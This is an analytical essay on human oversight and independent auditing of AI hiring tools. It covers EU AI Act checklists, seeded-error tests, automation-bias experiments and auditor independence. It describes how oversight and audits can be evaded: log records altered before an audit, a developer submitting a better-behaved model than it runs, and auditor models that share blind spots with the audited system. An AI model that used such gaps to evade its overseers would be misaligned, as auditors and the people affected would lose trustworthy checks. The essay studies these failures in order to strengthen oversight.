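| Version | What happens in March | What the auditor can establish in June |
|---|---|---|
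| Overseeable and auditable | A recruiter reads her CV, sees why the tool rejected her and puts her on the shortlist | Who reversed the rejection, when and why |
| Overseeable, not auditable | A recruiter does the same, but the software records nothing | Very little, beyond what the recruiter remembers |
| Auditable, not overseeable | The tool emails the rejection as soon as it has scored her CV | Her score, the model version and the fact that nobody could intervene |
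| Neither | The tool emails the rejection at once and deletes the file | Almost nothing, unless she has kept the email |

Auditing the version that is auditable but not overseeable comes too late for this woman, but it may still help people who apply in July. The version that is overseeable but not auditable is hard to oversee beyond individual rejections, because a systemic overseer who wants to compare men's and women's shortlisting rates needs data covering the whole month. A dashboard that kept running totals and deleted the CVs would be enough for this comparison, but would leave the auditor little to examine.

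Keeping better records can make oversight worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report whenever they override an output may decide against overrides they think they would struggle to justify. An employer that requires written reasons only for reversals should therefore expect fewer reversals, though well-documented ones. Requiring reasons for confirmations too would remove the imbalance but take up much more of the recruiters' time.

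### Does approval amount to oversight?

An employer accused of leaving its hiring to software might reply that a recruiter approves each rejection, and that people therefore oversee the tool. The argument needs several premises that the employer has not stated:

1. A recruiter approves each rejection before the tool sends it.
2. The recruiter has enough time to examine it.
3. The recruiter has information about the applicant besides the tool's verdict.
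4. The recruiter can refuse, and the refusal takes effect.
5. The recruiter is trying to catch bad rejections.

The employer has asserted only premise 1, and any of the others can be false while it is true.

Time is the easiest condition to check. The EDPS gives the example of social media moderators, who must judge within seconds whether flagged material is harmful. A recruiter who reviews 70 rejections a day would need nearly six hours at five minutes each. If she has only one hour, she can spend about 51 seconds on each, which may be enough to confirm that an applicant lacks a compulsory licence, but not to assess an unusual career.

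Premise 3 fails if the recruiter's screen shows only "score 41, reject", because she has no basis for disagreeing. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Its example is a tool that Durham police in England introduced in 2017 to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement alone does not establish quasi-automation, since officers who checked every case would also often agree with a good tool. It would help to know what they thought before they saw the score.

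Sterz and colleagues discuss showing people the output only after they have made up their own minds, because seeing a score first draws their attention to whatever fits it. The CV tool's review procedure makes this difficult because recruiters review only rejections, so they know the verdict on every CV before opening it. The employer could fix this by mixing in some shortlisted CVs without labelling them.

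Poland's public employment service is an example of missing authority. Between 2014 and 2019, it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers were also overworked, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess, so premises 2 and 3 were doubtful as well.

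Premise 5 was the main problem with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices. According to the EDPS, they in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume and many staff processed notices without proper review.

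If all five premises are true, the employer can fairly claim that recruiters oversee individual rejections, but not necessarily that anyone oversees the difference between men's and women's rejection rates. When volumes are high, the EDPS accepts that overseers may review a sample instead of approving every decision, but it warns that they will usually find errors after the decisions have taken effect and may miss errors outside the sample. The employer could solve the timing problem by holding all the emails until the review is finished, but an error in an unsampled case would still be caught only if the sample included a similar case.

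### Blame and legitimacy

Critics object that a duty to oversee a system gives the organisation someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues cite M. C. Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which an overseer absorbs responsibility for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. As the EDPS recounts, investigators found that her distraction had impaired her response, but also that Uber's design did not adequately ensure that she was overseeing the car. In the CV example, the log's reviewer field makes the reviews auditable, but it could similarly give the employer a named recruiter to blame.

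A related criticism is that oversight legitimises flawed systems. Sterz and colleagues attribute it partly to Ben Green, who studied 41 policy documents and questioned whether people can do what such policies require of them. If a provider can say that a human will catch the errors, it has less reason to remove them. The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. The provider assumed that doctors would notice, but many lacked the time, the tools or the understanding to challenge the recommendations. It is also odd that organisations often buy such systems because they consider human judgment unreliable, and then rely on it to correct them.

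Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. A recruiter who had 51 seconds and no CV lacked epistemic access, so she was not morally responsible for missing the error, though the employer that set her workload may well have been. This is a sound reply to the moral charge, but it may not save her job, and Sterz and colleagues caution against using their account as a blueprint for legal responsibility.

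The AI Act also offers a partial answer. It places the duties on providers and deployers, so the recruiter does not break Article 14 by missing a bad rejection. Under the article, oversight addresses risks that remain after the other requirements are met, so a provider cannot use a human reviewer to excuse an inaccurate model. It is less certain that authorities will enforce the article this way. Bauer argues that they can observe procedures, such as whether the deployer appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person can catch errors. This is too pessimistic if regulators can test overseers, though procedures are easier to check.

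Johann Laux goes further with his proposal of "institutionalised distrust", which the EDPS summarises. He would design institutions on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Organisations would have to justify using a system at all, publish the results of testing their oversight, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and answer to courts. The duties to justify and publish directly address the worry about legitimacy, because saying that a human is involved would no longer be enough. Involving several people is riskier, because Gaube and colleagues found a danger that overseers will rely on each other.

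The criticism is persuasive against a law that only requires appointing someone. It is weaker against a requirement that the system be overseeable, because an employer that gives its recruiters no time or authority fails that requirement. Sterz and colleagues argue more modestly for keeping oversight, noting that operators have sometimes caught automated errors and that the overall evidence is mixed.

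### Boards and regulators

People also say that a company's board or a regulator "oversees" the company's use of AI. Gaube and colleagues' definition covers some of this, since it allows several organisations to share the work. A board that receives a quarterly report can cancel the contract for the tool, so it has causal power over whether the company keeps using it. But it cannot put a woman rejected on 12 March back on the shortlist, and it knows only what managers put in the report.

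A tool's continued use can therefore be overseeable by a board even if its individual rejections are not. Article 14 also requires oversight of individual decisions, because the assigned overseers must be able to override the system "in any particular situation". An employer could not comply just by having an attentive board.

Some supervisory bodies lack even the power to stop a system. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

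Boards and regulators usually work from records after the event, so they depend more on auditability than on overseeability.

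## Testing whether people can oversee a system

An auditor can test whether a recruiter is able to catch the CV tool's mistakes by inspecting the arrangements for oversight, or by giving the recruiter some mistakes and counting how many she catches. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, call these approaches checklists and empirical testing, and expect tests under the AI Act to fall somewhere between the two.

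### Checklists and experiments

The sample checklist turns Article 14 into statements an auditor can tick. The auditor confirms that the overseer has been "made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs", has received adequate training, and has a stop button. For the CV tool, an auditor could do this in an afternoon by checking a training certificate and looking at the recruiter's screen. A recruiter who attended the training would pass even if they now confirm every rejection without reading it.

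Langer and colleagues also point out that such a list can be extended indefinitely, because each requirement can be split into more specific ones, for example about the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. Nobody has settled how often an auditor should go through the list again.

In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a score. These tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they take time and require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not apply to other settings, and may no longer hold after the provider updates the model or the recruiter changes jobs. An employer whose provider retrains the CV tool every week could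 not run a full experiment each time.

As a compromise, Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when the checklist gives an unclear result. But this would leave the most worrying overseers untested, those who clearly pass the checklist but catch nothing. Testing a few randomly chosen overseers, whatever their checklists show, would be safer.

### What real checklist items demand

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is a self-assessment for European Union institutions. The EDPS says it is not a formal compliance tool. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a longer checklist, written with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for providers whose hiring tools rely on another company's language model. It has 94 items and 488 guiding questions,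 40 of them on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to methods for verifying them.

The table applies some of these items to the CV tool. Punzi and colleagues give examples of evidence for the item on interpretation. The other entries under "evidence" are what an auditor could reasonably request.

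| Source | Item | Evidence for the CV tool | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS | Operators have a maximum workload for each shift | The quota, and a review log showing that recruiters kept to it | The quota is 300 rejections a day |
| EDPS | Operators have "stop-the-line" authority without risk of reprisal | The written rule, and interviews about the last time someone used it | Nobody has dared to use it |
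| EDPS | The organisation regularly injects anomalies and records the response | The accuracy and speed of recruiters in each exercise | The recruiters missed most of them |
| Punzi and colleagues | "How are override or reversal actions logged and traced?" | Log entries for a sample of reversals | Recruiters reverse the wrong cases |
| Punzi and colleagues | Overseers have information and tools for interpreting outputs | The explanations on the recruiter's screen, such as which features lowered a score | Recruiters misread them |
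| Buscemi and colleagues | Manual override: an operator can take control at any time | A demonstration on the running tool | Recruiters don't know when to take control |
| Buscemi and colleagues | Supervisory control: operators can supervise and intervene when necessary | Job descriptions, access rights and training records | Recruiters cannot recognise a bad rejection |

Buscemi and colleagues divide their methods into controls, which concern processes and documents, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. They class all seven of their methods for human agency and oversight as controls, whereas five of the seven for technical robustness and safety are tests. Treating manual override as a control does little harm, since an auditor can watch someone take over the tool. But whether operators are "able to supervise" depends on how well they perform, and an auditor who treats supervisory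 control as a control may judge it by reading a job description.

The questions from Punzi and colleagues are useful for exposing gaps in a design. One is about what happens to cases the system has already processed when someone halts it, as with the half-scored batch of applications. But none of the 40 questions on Article 14 is about how many errors overseers catch. The closest question is under the Act's transparency rules, where providers explain how they check that recruiters interpret outputs correctly, for example through a survey after release.

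The EDPS checklist goes further than the sample items from Langer and colleagues because some of its items are small experiments. Under the checklist, besides injecting anomalies, organisations should periodically test how operators decide without the system, measure their reaction times and audit a sample of logged decisions with different outcomes. At the checklist's example sampling rate of 10%, the employer would recheck about 147 rejections and 53 shortlistings a month. However, the employer can tick off each item by running the exercise and recording the result, even if it is bad.

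The EDPS also suggests two performance indicators for oversight, the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. An employer can read the override frequency from its log, but to calculate the detection rate it must know which outputs were wrong. Employers will therefore be tempted to report only the override frequency.

### A seeded-error test

Suppose testers give a recruiter 200 of the CV tool's rejections, nearly three days' work at the usual pace. A panel of experienced recruiters has already read the CVs and agreed that 160 of the rejections are correct and 40 are wrong. The recruiter doesn't know which are which. She overrides 28 of the wrong rejections, a hit rate of 70%, and 24 of the correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 15%.

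Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers cues until they seem to justify intervening. In the standard model, each rejection gives the recruiter a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. These impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for correct rejections and another, centred on a higher value, for wrong ones. She overrides when the impression exceeds her personal threshold. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

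*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate) = *z*(0.70) − *z*(0.15) ≈ 0.52 − (−1.04) = 1.56

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion *p* of the area to its left. A *d′* of zero means the recruiter cannot tell wrong rejections from correct ones.

A colleague who overrides 26% of the rejections at random would produce the same number of overrides:

| | Wrong rejections overridden (of 40) | Correct rejections overridden (of 160) | Total overrides | *d′* | Wrong decisions after review |
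|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 28 | 24 | 52 (26%) | 1.56 | 36 |
| Random colleague (on average) | 10.4 | 41.6 | 52 (26%) | 0 | 71.2 |

An auditor therefore learns little from an override count alone. An auditor who saw 52 overrides in the log could not tell whether the recruiter or the colleague had made them, even though the colleague's overrides leave the employer with far more wrong decisions than the 40 it would have had without review.

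*d′* also separates skill from caution. If the recruiter became more reluctant to override, her hits and false alarms would both fall, but her *d′* would stay the same. It is therefore useful for measuring whether the screen and the training let her recognise errors, but not whether she acts on enough of them.

With only 40 wrong rejections in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the recruiter's *d′* runs from about 1.1 to 2.0, so the test could not reliably distinguish her from someone noticeably better or worse. Her overall hit rate can also hide a difference between groups. If the wrongly rejected applicants were 20 men and 20 women, and she caught the wrong rejections of 18 men but only 10 women, her hit rate would still be 70%.

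### Experiments on overseers

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a seeded-error test on 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python. Each completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in two. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

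The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an overseer's assurance that the output looked fine is weak evidence. Time spent was more informative. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they caught a silent defect and 5.8 when they missed one, and those who caught the defect spent a larger share of the time not typing. Typing speed and cursor distance did not distinguish catches from misses, so counting a recruiter's clicks would be a poor way for an employer to measure oversight.

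Advanced programmers also fixed more of the silent defects than beginners did (57% compared with 17%), while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. Feedback, practice or both may explain the increase.

Discrimination is harder to catch than a bug because each decision can look reasonable. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people completed 1,526 hiring scenarios. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three applicants to interview. The CVs were similar in quality and signalled race through names and memberships. With no AI recommendations, or neutral ones, participants chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group,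 participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

The participants followed the AI whether its bias matched common American stereotypes or contradicted them, so their own prejudices probably don't explain the result. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, they mirrored the AI's recommendations when it was moderately biased, and their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations when it was severely biased. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made them up to 13% more likely to select applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. This provides some support for bias training, but the effect was much smaller than the AI's.

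The applicants in this experiment were about equally good, so almost no individual recommendation was wrong. A seeded-error test that scores decisions one at a time would have missed the problem. Testers also need to compare selection rates across many decisions.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants twelve times and earned money based on how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. One group worked alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the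 generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Those who worked alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. The warning would have satisfied a checklist item on making overseers aware of the risk, but the AI still changed whom they chose.

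Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was aversion to algorithms more than automation bias, because people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more when it matched those preferences. Results can therefore be discriminatory even when people often override the AI, which is another reason not to use the override rate as a measure of oversight.

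*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) is more encouraging. It examines which candidates recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted, using a score that is higher when the balance between men and women is fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters reviewed them, the score was 0.791, but recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched by hand reached 0.813. The fairest results came from searches that recruiters made by hand after looking at the recommendations. An employer could therefore report that oversight succeeded by comparing the reviewed recommendations with the AI alone, or that it failed by comparing them with the recruiters' own searches.

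### Do laboratory results carry over to workplaces?

Real recruiters may do better than these participants because they know the work, can lose their jobs, and may see a candidate again at interview. The professionals who discussed the experiment with Gaudeul and colleagues found it relevant to their work, but they questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the AI's advice. They also wanted more guidance on when to override that advice.

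Other differences suggest the opposite. In the same discussions, the professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so they may check less carefully for an employer that wants posts filled quickly than for a researcher. The laboratory allowed four minutes for five CVs, or 48 seconds each, and a recruiter with one hour for 70 rejections has about 51 seconds each, so the laboratory conditions were not unusually harsh.

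Taking a test can also change how people work. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants asked to oversee an AI that graded exams mostly began by grading all the exams themselves and comparing the marks. A recruiter with unlimited time could pass a 200-item test by judging every item herself, and then have to abandon that method under her normal workload. The test should therefore impose the same workload.

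The experiments are good evidence that people can miss errors and absorb an AI's bias while believing they are in control. But an employer can find out how often its own recruiters do this only by testing them.

### Rare errors

One in five rejections in the seeded-error test was wrong. If only 2% of the CV tool's 1,472 monthly rejections were wrong, that would be about 29 errors. Recruiters with the same hit and false-alarm rates as in the test would catch about 21 of them but also override about 216 correct rejections, so roughly ten of every eleven overrides would be mistakes.

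The employer would probably tell its recruiters to override less. If they cut their false-alarm rate to 2% with no change in sensitivity, their hit rate would fall to about 31%, and they would catch 9 of the 29. Raising the threshold for overriding would cause this loss even if the recruiters were neither bored nor careless.

Lapses in attention would weaken oversight further. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described no longer checking an AI "Once I know it is doing a good job". In the researchers' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The gap suggests that a failure makes people alert only briefly.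 But four of every six tasks in the experiment contained a defect, so it cannot show what happens when someone sees one error a week.

Testing at a realistic error rate is slow. If 2% of outputs are wrong, testers would need 2,000 outputs to include 40 errors, and one recruiter would take more than a month to review them. The employer could instead add one seeded error to each day's batch and total the results over two months. Recruiters who know about the seeded errors will be more vigilant than usual, so the results will reflect normal work only if the employer keeps seeding errors after the test.

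### What pass mark would be justified?

Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that organisations should rely on human overseers only where they have proof that the overseers prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece, argues that the law should require tests of human oversight. It cites British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice as evidence that oversight can work. But it also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

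Neither proposal settles how good an overseer has to be. A minimum *d′* would be simple, but review at the same *d′* can reduce harm in one setting and increase it in another. Suppose leaving a wrong rejection in place is three times as bad as a needless override, because the applicant loses the chance of a job while the employer conducts an extra interview. In the test with 40 wrong rejections, the recruiter's review halves the total harm, from 120 units (40 × 3) to 60 (12 × 3 + 24). With 2% of the month's rejections wrong, the same hit and false-alarm rates raise the total harm from about 88 units to 243. Review at those rates would then be worthwhile only if a missed error were more than ten times as bad as a needless override.

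A more defensible pass mark requires review to reduce expected harm, compared with no review, at the tool's error rate in use. The employer should fix the weights before seeing the results, just as it should choose a fairness threshold before calculating the impact ratio. It should also set a minimum hit rate for each group of applicants, so that good results for men cannot compensate for bad ones for women. Because a small test gives an imprecise result, the recruiters should pass only if the lower end of the confidence interval meets the pass mark.

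All this assumes that someone knows which rejections are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that anyone knows the right answer for much of what overseers judge. In hiring, for example, it is unclear whether the employer's overseer must accept the provider's interpretation of fairness, and views of the right answer can change over time. They conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that automation bias has occurred or that an oversight scheme is prone to it.

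The objection is strong for borderline applicants, about whom the panel of experienced recruiters would also disagree, but weak for plain mistakes, such as misreading a date or overlooking a required licence. Testers can plant such mistakes without a theory of fairness, and a recruiter who misses most of them is not overseeing the tool effectively under any interpretation of the term. However, a recruiter who catches all of them may still accept a biased ranking.

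### The draft oversight standards

The international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), went to a ballot of national standards bodies in November 2025, and the German consultation on it closed in February 2026. It covers human control and monitoring of AI systems in organisations of every type. Its title describes it as guidance, so it is unlikely to set a binding pass mark.

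The European draft matters more for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC cover human oversight in prEN 18229-3, a part of their trustworthiness framework separate from the one on logging. The German edition came out on 7 August 2026, and the consultation ran until 7 October. Its table of contents has headings for retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, and for the functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state. It also has headings for the time available to react and for overload, which both matter to a recruiter with 70 rejections a day.

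One clause, titled "Testing for automation bias", goes a step beyond the controls that Buscemi and colleagues list. It is evidently short, because it shares a page with the clause on awareness of automation bias and the start of the next topic, which leaves little room for sample sizes, error rates or pass marks. Under their accelerated procedure, CEN and CENELEC may leave requests for more detail to the next version.

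## Whether an outsider can audit the system independently

An employer can run a seeded-error test on its own recruiters and publish the result, but a rejected applicant has little reason to believe it. An outside auditor could be more convincing, but the CV tool's independent auditability can fail if the employer controls the auditor, limits what the auditor sees or alters the evidence.

Suppose the employer claims that a recruiter reviewed each of March's 1,472 rejections, when in fact nobody reviewed eight of them.

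- **The employer controls the auditor.** It hires a consultancy and hands over every record, including a mail log that another company keeps. The consultancy finds the eight rejections. But the employer has the right to approve the report, and the consultancy wants next year's contract, so the published version calls the reviews "substantially complete".
- **The auditor can't see enough.** A regulator appoints and pays the auditor, and the employer cannot touch the logs. However, the auditor may see only the review policy and the monthly totals, so the eight rejections stay hidden.
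- **The employer can alter the evidence.** The regulator's auditor may see everything, but the employer administers the server that holds the logs. Someone adds eight reviews the week before the audit, and the auditor reports in good faith that the claim is true.

Altered evidence is the hardest of these problems for a reader of the audit report to notice. Even an honest auditor doesn't know the records were doctored, so they can't disclose it in the report as they could a lack of access.

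### Assessments, audit trails and adherence

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, proposes audits based on three principles. Developers assess a system's risks before anyone uses it, the system keeps an audit trail while it runs, and it follows the rules of each place and industry where it operates. The principles are meant for life-critical systems, such as self-driving cars and medical devices, but they would also suit the CV tool. Before selling the tool, its provider would check whether it disadvantages women. The employer would log scores and reviews, and an auditor would compare the provider's findings and the employer's log with local employment law.

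They model the audit trail on an aircraft's flight recorder. They stress that a recorder alone does not explain a crash, because investigators also need witnesses, physical evidence and an agreed way of interpreting all of it. In their view, highly automated systems lacked both a standard recorder and a standard process for investigating accidents.

Falco and colleagues want insurers, courts and government agencies to share enforcement, since no single authority could check every organisation. Insurers could refuse to cover a company that has no risk assessment or log. Courts could treat an audit as part of the care they expect from a company, and agencies could require audits or reward them with tax benefits. Insurers would be less useful for the CV tool than for cars, because a car crash usually leads to a claim, but a woman who never learns that the tool wrongly rejected her won't make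 one.

The proposal is weaker on the auditor's own incentives. Falco and colleagues model it on financial auditing, where they say auditors' reports are trusted except in cases of malfeasance and fraud, such as Enron. That is a large exception, because investors most need an independent auditor when there is fraud. Falco and colleagues suggest that licensing, fines and the threat of disbarment could eventually deter auditors from falsifying their reports, but they don't say who should choose or pay the auditors.

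### Should the auditee pay?

Other industries have arranged independent audits in many ways. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu et al., 2022) surveys audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, mainly in the United States, and collects the research on which designs work.

The evidence against letting auditees choose and pay their auditors is fairly strong. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central pool than when the audited firm paid them. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and they are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that failed their car. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before. Auditors who also sell other services to the auditee have a further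 conflict of interest. Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client probably contributed to its failure to stop Enron from overstating its profits.

Raji and colleagues found similar problems in hiring software. HireVue, which sells automated interviews, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation for only one of its assessments and included no independent test of its data or models. Readers of the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In a "cooperative audit" of pymetrics, the company helped frame the auditors' questions.

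There is still a reasonable case for auditee-paid audits. Someone has to pay, and regulators lack the staff to audit every system. A contract also gives the auditor access, whereas outsiders may get legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. An auditor who stays with one client also learns how its systems work, which may be why the evidence on forcing companies to rotate their auditors is mixed.

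Safeguards can reduce the conflict of interest. In the survey by Raji and colleagues, every system in which auditees choose and pay their auditors also requires accreditation. After Enron, the United States created a board to inspect financial auditors, and one study found that its inspections improved quality by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and auditees, and limits on how much an auditor earns from one client. ForHumanity similarly bans preparing and auditing the same client within twelve months. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor on a fixed fee may still believe that future work depends on a favourable report.

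The arguments for auditee payment mostly support making auditees bear the cost, but they don't show that auditees should choose the auditor. An employer could pay a levy into a fund, and a regulator could appoint the auditors and pay them from it. The auditors would have a legal right of access, so they wouldn't need a contract with the employer to get it. This arrangement would raise the same money without letting the employer shop for a lenient auditor.

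The randomised trial supports such a fund, but it concerned pollution. Raji and colleagues also warn that the features of an audit system may depend on one another, so independence may do little good if the auditor has no access. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers, regulators, customers and industry levies as other sources of payment. They recommend none of them because there is so little evidence comparing them, though they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

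### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues focus on "frontier" AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence to place in an audit of a frontier developer.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
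|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for weeks or a few months by sending it inputs, with limited internal information | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months with partial access to key systems, internal documents and staff | The sampled areas are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Expected in early to mid-2026, with investment |
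| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Verifies hardware and tamper-evident logs continuously, with several separate teams and unannounced inspections | Nobody is using an unknown method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

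The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments, and the costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They describe some recent assessments as AAL-1, including the non-profit METR's review of an Anthropic risk report. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have some interest in demand for audits.

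The higher levels are meant to prevent what the paper calls "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company. A developer might submit its best-behaved model while running a riskier one internally, or change a system's settings after the audit. The same error could occur if the provider of the CV tool gave the auditor its standard version when the employer uses one with a higher cut-off score. An AAL-2 auditor would check that the audited system is the one in use, while an AAL-1 auditor would largely have to rely on the company's assurance that it is.

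The levels also set rules on auditor independence. AAL-1 requires ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures, AAL-2 adds waiting periods and limits how much an auditor can depend on one client, and AAL-3 requires someone other than the auditee to fund the audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion.

A single level is easy to understand, but it combines matters that can vary separately, such as the auditor's independence and access. A regulator might pay for a three-week test through an ordinary interface, while a developer might pay for a three-year audit with full access. The regulator's test would be an AAL-1 audit, and the developer's audit would miss AAL-3 only because the developer paid for it. A reader who saw only the levels would not know that the regulator's auditor had less information and the developer's auditor was less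 independent.

### Three grades instead of one

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) give an audit three grades, each from 0 to 3, to keep such differences visible. They write about AI agents both as the systems being audited and as the auditors.

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: which components do auditor and auditee share? | Evidence: who could have altered it undetected? |
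|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, safeguards and tools | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The provider or operator, who controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and set of tools, with at most a shared cloud service | Nobody after an outside witness has fixed the signed log, though the provider could invent an entry before then |
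| 3 | A regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No trained component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who had compromised the secure hardware that produced the record |

"Substrate" here means all the technical components on which a system's behaviour depends. If a developer won't disclose them, the substrate grade is at most 1. A human who repeats a check gets grade 3 for that check, because a person shares no software with the system.

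Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for evidence is stricter than the four integrity levels of Nian and colleagues. An employer that signs and hash-chains its own log can reach the top integrity level. But if the employer also holds the signing key, it could rewrite the log and sign it again. Without an outside witness, Ghanem and Al-Bander would give that log a 1.

The grades don't measure how much the auditor may see, except that the top grade for control includes enforceable access. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat depth of access separately because an auditor can have full access to records that the auditee has altered. They also require each important record to include whether the observation was complete, what it covered and what it left out, because even a well-protected log can have gaps.

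Ghanem and Al-Bander say that a classifier that scores applications for a human to decide on needs only a conventional audit. The CV tool is close to that description, but the grades become relevant if the provider turns it into an agent that sends rejections on its own. Any auditor who uses a language model to reread 2,000 applications should also check whether that model shares components with the CV tool. Auditors' use of such tools currently gets little scrutiny. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

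### How shared blind spots weaken a second opinion

Suppose a CV-screening tool uses a language model that undervalues foreign qualifications. If an auditor uses the same model to check the tool's rejections, it may rate them as reasonable. The auditor could then repeat the tool's mistakes despite being financially independent of everyone involved.

Let *p* be the probability that each of two reviewers misses a given fault, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. If the misses were independent, both reviewers would miss the fault with probability *p*². Correlation adds the covariance of the two misses, which is *ρp*(1 − *p*):

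Pr(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, the results are:

| Correlation of misses (*ρ*) | Calculation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.04 + 0.16 | 20% |

If the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 1, the second reviewer finds no faults that the first missed. If it is 0.5, together they miss three times as many faults as two independent reviewers would.

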